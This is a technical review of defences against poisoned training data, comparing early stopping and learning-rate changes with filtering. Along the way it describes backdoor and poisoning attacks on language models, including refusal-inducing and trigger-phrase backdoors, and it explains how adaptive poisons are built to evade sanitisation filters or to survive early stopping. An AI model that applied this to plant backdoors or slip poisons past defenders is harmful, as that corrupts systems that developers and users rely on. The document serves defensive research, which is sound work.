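# Defending against poisoned training data by changing the training schedule

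## Poisoned data, and the two ways to defend against it

In a data poisoning attack on a machine-learning system, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model does something its developer did not intend. These examples are called poisons. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Since then, researchers have poisoned spam filters, image classifiers, malware detectors and language models. Most defences try to find and remove the poisons. Others leave the data alone and change how the model is trained, for instance by stopping training earlier.

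*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the three main kinds of poisoning with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. An availability poison lowers the model's accuracy on all ordinary inputs, so that it starts to misread stop signs in general as speed-limit signs. A targeted poison makes the model misread one particular input, such as one photograph of a stop sign, and that input needs no special mark. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger (a phrase, pattern or image patch that the attacker chose). The backdoored classifier reads stop signs correctly unless they carry the sticker that serves as its trigger.

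Availability poisoning is the oldest of the three. In one early attack that NIST describes, the attacker sent spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter that trained on it began to discard legitimate mail. The technique also has a defensive use. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists "unlearnable examples" among the ways to protect data. The owner alters the data slightly before publishing it, so that anyone who trains on it without permission gets a poor model.

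Researchers measure an attack by its success rate and the model's clean accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, those inputs carry the trigger; for targeted poisons, researchers usually repeat the attack on many targets and count how often it succeeds. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs that the attacker has not altered. A good backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so routine testing misses it. An availability poison aims only to lower clean accuracy, so it has no separate success rate.

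### What happens in a training run

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to reduce the loss, a score of how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. The training program takes a small batch of examples, works out which way each parameter should move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves it a little:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

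Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that the developer saves partway through training. The developer also holds some examples out of training as a validation set and judges progress by the model's accuracy on them.

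The training schedule sets how long training runs, at what learning rate, and in what order the data and the model's layers are introduced. Early stopping means ending the run before its normal end, or keeping a checkpoint from before then. Developers did this long before anyone worried about attackers, because a model that trains for too long can start to memorise its examples and do worse on new ones.

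Suppose 100 of a dataset's 10,000 examples are poisoned, and training normally lasts ten epochs. Over the full run, the model trains on poisoned examples 1,000 times. Stopping after two epochs cuts that to 200, but it also cuts training on clean examples by the same proportion, from 99,000 presentations to 19,800. So stopping early helps only if the model learns the task in fewer epochs than it needs to learn the poison.

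The validation set is not much help in deciding when to stop training, at least against a backdoor. If its examples do not contain the trigger, accuracy on them can be equally good before and after the model has learned the backdoor. A defender may have to stop while validation accuracy is still rising, and give up some clean accuracy for protection.

### Who controls what

A threat model describes what the attacker and the defender can each do. In the usual one for this subject, the attacker controls some of the data and the defender controls training. Cinà and colleagues explain that this situation is common because gathering and labelling data is expensive, so people take data from outside sources and then train a model from scratch or fine-tune one (train a ready-made model further on a smaller dataset). They also describe a customer handing the whole training job to an untrusted company.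 A schedule defence doesn't help in that case, because the attacker sets the schedule.

Developers of language models take much of their data from the open web. They filter it, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that the filters are designed to remove low-quality or unnatural text, not specifically to catch text that an adversary planted.

Experiments differ widely in how much of the data the attacker controls, which affects how seriously to take their results. Cinà and colleagues regard a small fraction as realistic, and remark that an attack's success is hardly surprising if the attacker controls most of the training set. (Unlearnable examples are a partial exception, because the "attacker" owns the data and can alter all of it.) The attacker's knowledge also varies. In some experiments, the attacker can see everything about the victim's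 model. In others, the attacker designs the poisons on a surrogate model, an approximation of the victim's, and hopes they also work on the real one.

### Removing the poison, or not learning it

A detection defence scores the training examples, flags suspicious ones, and removes them or gives them less weight. A schedule defence changes the training schedule without trying to tell poisoned examples from clean ones. Surveys group defences slightly differently. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them by whether they act before, during or after training, and its "during" group includes both methods that select reliable examples and methods that weaken the poison during optimisation. Cinà and colleagues separate "training data sanitization" from "robust training", but robust training is much broader than scheduling. It also includes ensembles of models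 that vote, added noise, and differential privacy, a technique that limits how far any one example can influence the result.

Sanitisation, in their account, needs access to the training data and sometimes a small set of examples known to be clean, but it can run without changing the training process. Robust training needs control over the training algorithm and the model's parameters, but no clean set. The more important difference seems to be what the defender must know about the poison. Someone building a detector has to guess what poisons look like, or at least how they differ from the rest of the data, while someone setting a protective schedule has to guess when the model will learn them.

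A filter throws away good examples along with bad ones, and a careful filter, such as a language model that reads every example, uses computing time before training begins. A shorter or gentler schedule needs no extra computing time and may save some, but it can leave the model undertrained. This probably does the most harm on the rare and difficult parts of the task, which a model tends to learn late and which may be what the developer most wanted it to learn.

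Successful filtering removes the poison from the dataset, so anyone can reuse the data. A successful schedule defence leaves every poison in place, and anyone who later trains on the same data for longer may well get the backdoor. But if a filter misses a poison, the model trains on it for an ordinary full-length run with no further defence.

Filters can work very well on poisons that look suspicious, but they fail when poisons look clean. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of poisons that work indirectly on language models during pretraining, a standard quality classifier rated every poison as low quality, but the researchers had made no effort to disguise them. Less conspicuous poisons are harder to filter. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the rates at which web-data filters kept published sets of poison and their clean counterparts differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and the filters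 sometimes kept more of the poison. One set consisted of text in the style of film reviews, with a rare word as the backdoor's trigger.

That set survived 3.4 points less often than clean reviews when the filters ran one after another, and a filter for improbable wording caused the entire difference. The published text pipelines omit that filter, and they showed no difference. These filters check quality and weren't built to detect poison, so the result is better evidence about current practice than about what detection could achieve.

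*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of detection. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions concisely. They then deleted every answer in which pattern matching or a language-model judge found a trace of the target. The remaining data looked like a set of short answers ("Explain what an API is." "A software intermediary."). Other models trained on it still picked up the preference, which the researchers measured by asking 50 variants of "Name your favourite ___". With Ronald Reagan as the target, the attack success rate ranged from 6% on one model to 96% on another, compared with zero after training on clean data.

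None of the 11 data-level defences tested consistently stopped the attack. One gave the judge a full description of the attack, and another had a different model paraphrase every answer. Simpler versions of the same filters did stop standard attacks. The main caveat is that the datasets were 100% poisoned unless the researchers stated otherwise, a far higher share than in the usual threat model. In mixtures with less poisoned data, the effect depended on the poisoned share.

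A schedule defence does not depend on how harmless the poisoned data looks. It fails when the model learns the poison as early as the task, because then stopping training at any point cannot produce a model that has learned the task but not the poison.

Hybrids fall between the two families and use the model's behaviour during training to find the poisons. The usual signal is the loss on each example. If the model learns poisons late, their loss stays high while the loss on clean examples falls, and the defender can drop the high-loss examples. Anti-Backdoor Learning, an image defence that Wang and Luan place among the training-time methods, relies on the reverse pattern, in which the model learns the backdoor first and low loss is suspicious. A hybrid can leave a cleaner dataset behind, as a filter does, but it has the same weakness as a schedule defence. If the model learns poisons and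 clean examples at similar speeds, the loss barely separates them, and if the defender has guessed the order wrongly, the method removes good data and keeps the poison.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that teaches a language model to refuse requests on topics the attacker chooses. The researchers trained Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisons, and then removed the half with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poisons, while removing half the examples at random would have removed about 50%. They attribute the result to refusals being easier to learn than proper answers, which contradicts the defense's premise that the model learns the benign task first.

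### Attacks designed against the defence

An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows the defence and sets out to beat it. If a defence hasn't been tested against adaptive attacks, a good result shows only that it stops attackers who don't know about it. NIST reports that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences against evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model, by tailoring an attack to each. For poisoning, in 2022 Cinà and colleagues listed only four papers with adaptive attacks, and the ones on backdoors tended to break the same few defences.

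One of the four, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), is a good model for how to do it. It tested five common filters, which between them measured an example's distance from the centre of its class, its distance from its nearest neighbours, its loss, and its fit with the main directions of variation in the data. The filters stopped every earlier attack that the researchers tried. Each filter discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class. The attacker could add poisons equal to 3% of the clean data, so even a filter that ranked every poison as more anomalous than every clean example would also have discarded about 2% of the clean examples.

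They wrote the attack as an optimisation problem with the filters built in:

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F} \; \text{test error}(\hat\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)$$

$D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the poisons, and $F$ the region of examples that the filters let through. The attacker looks for the poisons inside $F$ that do the most damage once the defender has trained on everything. This is expensive to solve directly, since each candidate set of poisons implies a new training run. Two ideas make it manageable:

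- The attacker puts the poisons close together. A point with several near-identical neighbours does not look isolated, and a model has more reason to fit a cluster than a stray point, which brings the loss down too. For the linear two-class models in the study, the researchers proved that two distinct points, one per class, are enough to match any larger set of poisons, given a fixed $F$ that is convex for each class.
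- The attacker first picks "decoy" parameters, which have high test error but fit the clean training data tolerably well, and then solves for poisons that would lead training to them. At a minimum of the loss the pulls of all the examples cancel, so (leaving regularisation aside) the poisons only have to balance the clean data at that one point. The attacker can also require them to have low loss there, which defeats the loss filter.

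With the filters in place, these attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Much of this increase depended on the adaptation. A more basic version, optimised against two of the filters but not clustered, raised Enron error to no more than 11% under the loss filter or the filter based on directions of variation. The attack was also fast, with one variant reaching 17% error in 27 seconds on two processor cores.

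These results have limits. The main experiments used linear classifiers, the attacks were weaker on two other datasets, and the attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues justify giving the attacker this knowledge by arguing that a defence should work against a well-informed attacker. Their two faster attacks still raised Enron error to 16.5% and 19.0% without the test set, compared with 22.6% and 23.7% with it. Wrong guesses about the defender's optimisation algorithm or loss function weakened the attacks more, mainly because the loss filter then caught more of the poisoned points.

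Regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters small, limits how far any single example can move a model. Cinà and colleagues cite work in which more strongly regularised classifiers resisted poisoning better, but Koh and colleagues found, as a side result, that more regularisation can make the defender more vulnerable. Early stopping, a schedule defence, also limits how closely a model fits its data, so it may not always protect against poisoning either.

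Their attack assumes that the defender trains to the minimum of the loss, so it cannot be used unchanged against a schedule defence. An attacker who expects early stopping needs poisons that work by the checkpoint the defender will keep. The natural way to make them is to train a surrogate model with the defender's learning rate and number of epochs, optimise the poisons on its early checkpoints, and cover a range of stopping points if the exact one is secret. A schedule that has been tested only against poisons built for a full-length run has passed roughly the same test as the five filters had before 2018.

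## Why the order of learning matters, with a worked calculation

For a linear model with a squared loss (the penalty is the square of the error), we can calculate exactly how much of the task and how much of the poison the model has learned whenever training stops.

Take one pattern in the data and one parameter, $w$, that represents it. The parameter starts at 0, and at 1 the model has learned the pattern completely. The loss on the pattern is

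$$L(w) = \frac{s}{2}(1-w)^2$$

where $s$ is the pattern's strength. The slope of this loss is $-s(1-w)$, so one step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta s(1-w)$ to $w$. Every step therefore closes the same fraction, $\eta s$, of whatever gap remains. After $t$ steps the gap has shrunk to $(1-\eta s)^t$, and the fraction of the pattern that the model has learned is

$$1-(1-\eta s)^t$$

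*Why Momentum Really Works*, an online tutorial on optimisation, shows step by step how a linear model of many patterns splits into independent problems of this kind. Training converges as long as $\eta s$ is between 0 and 2 for every pattern. Above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last.

A pattern's strength depends on how common and how prominent it is. If a share $q$ of the examples contain the pattern, and it enters each of them as a number of size $a$ (such as the brightness of a patch), then averaging the squared error over the dataset gives $s = qa^2$. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses the version without $a$, where the strength of a class is its share of the data. An attacker can strengthen a poison by adding copies or choosing a more prominent trigger.

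### The calculation

Set the learning rate to 0.1, the strength of the clean pattern to 1 and that of the poison to 0.1. (A poison in 1% of the examples has this strength if its trigger is about 3.2 times as prominent as the clean pattern, since $0.01 \times 3.2^2 \approx 0.1$.)

| Steps | Clean pattern learned | Poison learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% |
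| 300 | 100% | 95% |

If the defender stops training after 30 steps, the model has learned nearly all of the clean pattern and about a quarter of the poison. The gap between the two is widest after 25 steps, at 71 percentage points.

These percentages measure how fully the model has learned each feature, not how often the attack succeeds. Suppose a fully learned trigger pushes the output twice as hard as the clean evidence pushes the other way. At step 30 the trigger's push is 0.52 and the clean evidence's is 0.96, so the attack fails. At step 69 the trigger's push becomes the stronger of the two, and the success rate on typical inputs jumps from 0 to 100%. In real data the strength of the evidence varies from input to input, which would smooth out the jump, but a backdoor can still appear over a fairly short stretch of training.

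Now cut the learning rate to 0.01 and train for 300 steps instead of 30. The model learns 95% of the clean pattern and 26% of the poison, almost exactly as before. If the defender cuts the rate but keeps to 30 steps, the figures are 26% and 3%, and three steps at the original rate would have given 27% and 3%. For small $\eta s$,

$$(1-\eta s)^t \approx e^{-s\eta t}$$

so the learning rate and the number of steps matter only through their product. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derive the exponential form and bound the error of the approximation. They also prove that stopping at a given $\eta t$ has at most 1.69 times the expected error of ridge regression, a standard form of regularisation, with its penalty set to $1/(\eta t)$. In this model, early stopping and a lower learning rate are the same defence.

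One can also eliminate $\eta t$ altogether. By the time the model has learned a fraction $c$ of the clean pattern, it has learned roughly

$$p = 1-(1-c)^{s_p/s_c}$$

of the poison, where $s_p$ and $s_c$ are the two strengths. Neither the learning rate nor the number of steps appears in this formula. The defender's schedule picks a point on the curve, but the curve itself depends only on the data.

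### Whether the model learns the poison later, together or first

Suppose the defender insists on 95% of the clean pattern. The formula then gives the share of the poison that comes with it.

| Poison's strength relative to the clean pattern | Poison learned |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | nearly 100% |

When the poison is weaker than the clean pattern, the model learns it later and early stopping helps, as experimenters have found with some poisoned text classifiers. But the poison has to be much weaker. If it is half as strong as the clean pattern, the model still learns more than three quarters of it before training stops.

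The attacker can remove the gap by raising the poison's strength from 0.1 to 1. That takes ten times as many copies (10% of the data instead of 1%) or a trigger 3.2 times as prominent as before. A simpler pattern also works if the model's features already respond to it strongly. The model then learns both patterns at the same rate, reaching 96% of each after 30 steps, so stopping earlier reduces learning of the task as much as learning of the poison.

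If the poison has strength 1 and the clean pattern has strength 0.1, the model learns the poison first. After 30 steps it has learned 96% of the poison and 26% of the clean pattern, so early stopping keeps about the worst checkpoint of the run. With longer training, the model learns the rest of the clean pattern but keeps the poison. Models also learn some image backdoors first, and Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on this.

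A short schedule also does the most harm to the rare parts of the task, because in the model a part with strength 0.1 is only 26% complete at step 30, the same as the poison. Kunstner and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small GPT-2 language model on Wikipedia text. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the loss fell on common words but barely fell on the rarest ones.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) varied the amount of poison and the length of training in real image classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network, ResNet-18, on photographs from ten classes. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 42% of triggered test images after 10 epochs and on 53% after 50. With 15% poisoned, the figures were 88% and 89%. The shorter run lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points in both cases, but it reduced the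 backdoor's success rate by 11 points at the smaller dose and only one point at the larger. This fits the model, though the comparison has only two stopping points and both doses are large. In simpler classifiers, some settings gave high clean accuracy and a weak backdoor, but there were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible.

### What the linear model leaves out

The linear model assumes that each pattern's strength stays fixed throughout training. A deep network builds its own features during training, so a pattern that is weak at the start can become strong once the network has a feature that detects it. The linear model is a fair approximation for very wide networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) compared true and random labels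 on pairs of image classes in that setting. The network fitted the true labels quickly because they lined up with the strong directions in the data. The random labels took longer because they spread almost evenly over strong and weak directions. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) uses the same mechanism to explain why such models can fit structure before noise. Neither result shows that a network learns poisons late, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is also structure, and often very simple structure.

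Adaptive optimisers break the link between strength and speed. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. Kunstner and colleagues study a simplified version, sign descent, which moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the downhill direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(w))$$

In the worked example, $w$ goes from 0 to 1 in ten steps of 0.1, regardless of the pattern's strength. After five steps the model has learned half of the clean pattern and half of the poison, so the gap the defender wanted to use is gone.

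Real networks share parameters between patterns, so Adam may not equalise the patterns this neatly, but experiments show the effect. Kunstner and colleagues took a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per class and added roughly 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by copying old images and putting a barcode in a corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, whereas Adam made progress on both the old and new classes. A small mark that determines the label closely resembles a backdoor trigger, although the barcodes were not an attack and the researchers measured only the training loss. If a model learns a poison late only because the poison is rare, switching to Adam may make the model learn it earlier.

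Changing the learning rate during a run makes little difference in the linear model, where only the sum of the rates over all steps matters, but in deep networks it can reverse the order of learning. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, added a small patch to CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes). A network with a low initial learning rate memorised the patch immediately and did worse on unpatched images as a result. A network with a high initial rate ignored the patch until the researchers lowered the rate. So a defender who starts with a lower rate could cause the network to learn a patch-like poison earlier, which is the opposite of what the linear model predicts.

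They explain this with a two-layer network and two kinds of pattern. One is simple but noisy, so the network needs many examples to learn it well. The other is intricate but almost free of noise, so a flexible network can memorise it from a few. In their theorem, 20% of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the memorisable one, and 60% both. At a high learning rate, noise in the updates keeps the network from learning the memorisable pattern, so it learns the noisy one from the 80% of examples that contain it. At a low learning rate, the network learns the memorisable pattern first. It then learns little more from the examples with both patterns, so it learns the noisy one from only the 20% of examples that contain nothing else.

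The proof depends on the network's loss being non-convex, which means training can end in different solutions depending on its path. A strongly convex problem, such as ridge regression, has a single solution. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, also found that the initial rate changes what a network learns. The best results came from a narrow range of fairly high rates, which led networks to learn a small set of features relevant to the task. With rates that were too low, networks learned all features at once. The linear model is probably a better guide to fine-tuning, where rates are usually low throughout and the parameters move less.

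### When stopping early helps against random labels

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) challenges the usual argument for early stopping, which is based on label noise, where some training labels are wrong at random. They trained image networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 cars that were each randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". Over 1,500 epochs, they tracked the error on new cats and dogs and the share of the training cars that the network had not yet fitted.

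Small and shallow networks got worse on new images of cats and dogs as they memorised the randomly labelled cars, so stopping early helped. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had fitted every car, and barely deteriorated after that. The researchers therefore hypothesise that large, deep image networks with competitive accuracy gain nothing from early stopping, even under heavy label noise. The pattern broadly held when they used Adam, changed the learning rate or batch size, or varied the share of random labels up to 80%. When they put the random labels on cats and dogs instead of cars, some architectures still got visibly worse late in training.

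Their theory covers kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Each direction in the data follows the exponential formula above with its strength raised from $s$ to $s+b$. Here $b$ is the kernel's capacity to fit individual labels, relative to its capacity to learn the shared rule. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, early stopping helps exactly when

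$$b < \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

The threshold is 1.45 with 20% random labels and 5.28 with 50%, so with more noise, more kernels benefit from stopping. This boundary gives the phase diagram its three regimes:

- Below the threshold, the kernel has little separate capacity for exceptions. Fitting them disturbs the shared rule, and the test error falls and then rises.
- Above it, the test error keeps falling until the model has fitted every label, but it ends higher than the best kernel's.
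- At the threshold, the fully trained model has the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

Even below the threshold, the benefit can be small. For one kernel, the researchers' map shows gains of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The researchers leave open the question of how deep networks come to behave like the better kernels.

For deliberate poisons, the result matters mainly because it shows what early stopping can sacrifice. If a large image network reaches its best accuracy only after it has memorised every odd example, a defender who stops before that point loses some accuracy and can't expect better generalisation in return. The result also suggests that randomly wrong labels, the crudest availability poison, are not much of a reason to stop such a network early. The same reasoning doesn't extend to optimised poisons, because their effects on training reinforce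 each other instead of conflicting as those of random labels do.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová judge stopping times only by the error on clean cats and dogs, so the hypothesis does not imply that early stopping is useless against backdoors or targeted poisons. If an attacker had labelled all 1,400 cars "dog", the network would probably have learned to call new cars dogs, yet the error on cats and dogs might have been just as low.

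## Text classifiers and instruction-tuned models: stopping early compared with filtering

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried early stopping and filtering on the same text classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 67,439 examples from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and added 50 poisoned examples (less than 0.1% of the data). They wanted the model to label any sentence about "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive, however scathing it was. Because the trigger is the film's name, people who review the film will type it themselves, and the attacker doesn't need to tamper with anything after training.

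To measure success, the researchers took 100 negative sentences from the validation data, swapped the main noun phrase for the trigger, and counted how many the poisoned model called positive. They used two kinds of poison:

- The plain kind is a negative sentence that contains the trigger and has a positive label. Fifty of these gave a 100% success rate for each of the three trigger phrases they tried. A defender who suspects a particular phrase can find these poisons with a text search.
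- The concealed kind shares no words with the trigger. One example is "J flows brilliant is great". Fifty of these gave a success rate of 49% for the James Bond trigger.

In all of the experiments, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1% (from 94.8% to 94.7%).

The team then tracked the plain James Bond attack during training. Its success rate climbed gradually, while accuracy on ordinary sentences rose much faster and then largely levelled off. For a period early in training, the model therefore classifies ordinary reviews well while the backdoor still fails on many inputs. Wallace and colleagues describe stopping there as a moderate defence that sacrifices some accuracy. They show the result as a curve for a single trigger phrase and give no figures for any particular stopping point.

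### Two filters on the same task

The first filter used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The concealed poisons are often not fluent English, so they should have high perplexity. The researchers used GPT-2 small to rank the 6,970 full sentences in the training set, leaving out the fragments of those sentences that make up most of the 67,439 examples. After inspecting 622 sentences, about 9% of the list, they had found 18 of the 50 poisons.

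Picking sentences at random would have found four or five, so perplexity does help somewhat. But genuine film reviews in the dataset also contain strange sentences, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside, #9 never quite ignites".

The second filter works only if the defender already knows the trigger and has seen the model misbehave. The defender collects the misclassified test sentences that contain the trigger, measures how close each training sentence is to the nearest of them in the model's internal representation, and inspects the closest first. Inspecting 1,555 training sentences this way, or 22% of the list, found 42 of the 50 poisons. Inspecting the same number at random would have found about 11. Both filters required roughly 35 inspections per poison found.

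Early stopping requires no inspection of the data and no knowledge of the attack, but these results don't show that it works better than filtering. The researchers tested early stopping on plain poisons and the filters on concealed ones. For early stopping they measured how often the attack worked, while for the filters they counted the poisons found and did not retrain the model on the remaining data. It is therefore unknown whether the 32 poisons that the perplexity filter missed would still install a working backdoor.

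It's hard to say which defence the mismatch favours. Perplexity filtering would probably do worse on the plain poisons, which are fluent sentences with the wrong label. Early stopping might do better against the concealed poisons, because they are weaker. But it might also do worse, because the researchers optimised those poisons to affect the model immediately (see the discussion of informed attackers below).

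### No signal for when to stop

Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that the defender can't measure the attack's success rate, and so has no good criterion for how early to stop.

In their own experiments, they followed standard practice and stopped each run when validation accuracy peaked, but the plain poisons still reached a 100% success rate.

One option is for the defender to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up, say 5%, and keep the checkpoint that falls that far short of a full run. This fixes the accuracy loss but leaves the benefit unknown, because the same checkpoint could come well before the model learns one poison and well after it learns another. A defender could also plant a harmless trigger and watch how quickly the model learns it. Neither this study nor the 2023 study below tested that, and the result would only be informative about poisons of similar strength.

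### Instruction-tuned models

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can follow instructions for tasks it has not seen. Developers often gather this data from users and volunteers, which gives an attacker the chance to submit poisoned examples.

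The researchers used Tk-Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model based on Google's T5, mostly in a version with 3 billion parameters. They trained it for ten epochs on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half on sentiment and half on toxic language. Five of the datasets contained a total of 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of all the data. Each was a negative text that included the trigger phrase "James Bond" and was labeled positive. The researchers then inserted the phrase into negative texts from 13 other datasets and counted how often the model classified them as positive.

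After ten epochs the model did so 92.8% of the time, although it had not been trained on any of the 13 datasets. Most of the rise came after three to six epochs. Validation accuracy rose much earlier, as it had in 2020. The team tried three defences against this attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Validation accuracy lost | Epochs of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – | 10 |
| Stop after two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5% | 2 |
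| Cut the learning rate tenfold | 29.9% | 8.0% | 10 |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, then retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% | about 12 |

(The last figure assumes two epochs to score the data and the usual ten to retrain.)

Stopping early gives the lowest attack success rate and needs the least computing, while filtering reduces accuracy the least. For each 1% of accuracy lost, early stopping lowers the success rate by about 16 points and filtering by about 19, so neither is clearly better. One setting of each isn't enough to rank them, because a defender could also remove more than 6.3% of the data, catching more poisons and losing more accuracy, or stop after three epochs instead of two. The lower learning rate, however, does worse than early stopping in every column.

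The early-stopping figure relies partly on hindsight. The researchers could see the attack's success rate at every epoch, and two epochs is just before that rate rises steeply. A defender who guessed four or five would have kept more accuracy, but perhaps also most of the backdoor. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a real victim would have to judge how much accuracy to give up to guard against an attack that may not exist.

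The right time to stop also depends on the model. Larger versions of Tk-Instruct reached the same misclassification rate in fewer epochs, and with 100 poisons the 3-billion-parameter model made the errors the attacker wanted more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter one. So a rule of two epochs, tuned on a 3-billion-parameter model, might be too late for an 11-billion-parameter one. Larger models aren't always more vulnerable, though. In a second attack, which made the model produce gibberish on any task when the trigger appeared, the 11-billion-parameter model's scores dropped by 25.0 points on average, compared with 36.9 for the smallest model. The researchers didn't test either kind of defence against that attack.

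They also made correctly labelled poisons from texts that were only marginally positive. A hundred of these gave a success rate of 55.6%. Stopping early reduced this rate too, but the filtering experiment covered only mislabelled poisons. The filter might do worse on correctly labelled ones, since it relies partly on wrong labels producing a high loss.

### The filter has to stop at the right time too

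The filter in the table is one of the hybrids described earlier, because it relies on the model learning poisons late. The researchers trained the model for two epochs, then ranked the training examples from highest loss to lowest. The top 6.3% contained half of the poisons. In a dataset of about 5,000 examples, removing that 6.3% discards roughly 315 examples, of which 50 are poisons and 265 are clean.

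They then asked how much data the filter would have to remove to catch half of the poisons if it used a different checkpoint:

| Checkpoint used to measure the loss | Data removed to catch half of the poisons |
|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After two epochs | 6.3% |
| After six epochs | 53.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the model has a high loss on nearly everything, so the poisons stand out only a little. After two epochs, it has learned much of the task but little of the poison, so the poisons have a much higher loss than the clean examples. By the sixth epoch, it has learned the poisons too, and the filter does slightly worse than removing examples at random, which would catch half of the poisons by removing half of the data.

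Filtering by loss and stopping early both require a checkpoint from after the model has learned the task but before it has learned the poison, and nothing in the training data shows when that is. Filtering may make a badly chosen checkpoint easier to notice, because the defender can check whether the flagged examples seem suspicious, while early stopping flags no examples to check.

Checkpoint timing may also help explain why a loss filter did no better than random removal in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*. The paper attributes this to refusals being easy to learn, but the model had trained for six epochs before filtering. Judging by the Tk-Instruct numbers, a filter could fail that badly just because the checkpoint came too late. Both explanations could be true, and testing earlier checkpoints would help separate their effects.

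Running the filter at its best setting requires first training the two-epoch model, which already has a lower attack success rate (21.4%) than the model retrained on the filtered data (35.2%). The extra ten epochs recover 1.5% of accuracy. A defender could also combine the methods by filtering with the two-epoch checkpoint and then retraining for only two or three epochs. Wan and colleagues didn't report testing this, but it seems like the natural next step, since the 50 remaining poisoned examples would have less time to affect the model.

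### Why did the lower learning rate do worse?

In the linear model of learning speed, how much a model learns depends only on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. Ten epochs at a tenth of the rate should therefore have the same effect as one epoch at the full rate. A model trained this way should learn less of the task and less of the poison than one stopped after two epochs at the full rate.

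As predicted, accuracy fell more, by 8.0% instead of 4.5%. But the attack success rate was 29.9%, higher than the 21.4% after two epochs, which contradicts the rest of the prediction. There are several possible explanations, and the published figures aren't enough to choose between them.

The most likely explanation is that the success rate includes ordinary mistakes. The researchers count a success whenever the model labels a negative text containing the trigger as positive, and a poorly trained model will sometimes do that without any poison. If an unpoisoned model trained at the low rate got 20% of these texts wrong, the poison would account for only about 10 points of the 29.9%. The larger loss of accuracy makes this plausible. Training an unpoisoned model on the same schedule and subtracting its error rate would test this, but the paper gives no such baseline for the low learning rate.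 The same correction would apply to the 21.4%, so early stopping may also be more effective than it looks.

Chance could also explain part of the gap. Results varied somewhat between training runs with different poisons and random seeds. In a separate comparison, 100 mislabelled poisons chosen by the same method had a success rate of about 70%, rather than 92.8%, although the model's size wasn't reported. Given these results, a difference of 8.5 points may not mean much.

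The third possibility is that a low learning rate does favour learning the poison, as it favoured learning the small patch in Li, Wei and Ma's image experiment. But they trained a network from scratch, and even the higher of the two fine-tuning rates is small, so the effect may not carry over.

An adaptive optimiser alone would not explain the result. Even with sign descent, progress depends only on the sum of the step sizes, so ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate would again match one epoch at the full rate.

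Whichever explanation is right, this experiment gives a defender no reason to lower the learning rate instead of stopping early. The low-rate run took five times as long and did worse on both measures.

### The same trade-off in an image encoder

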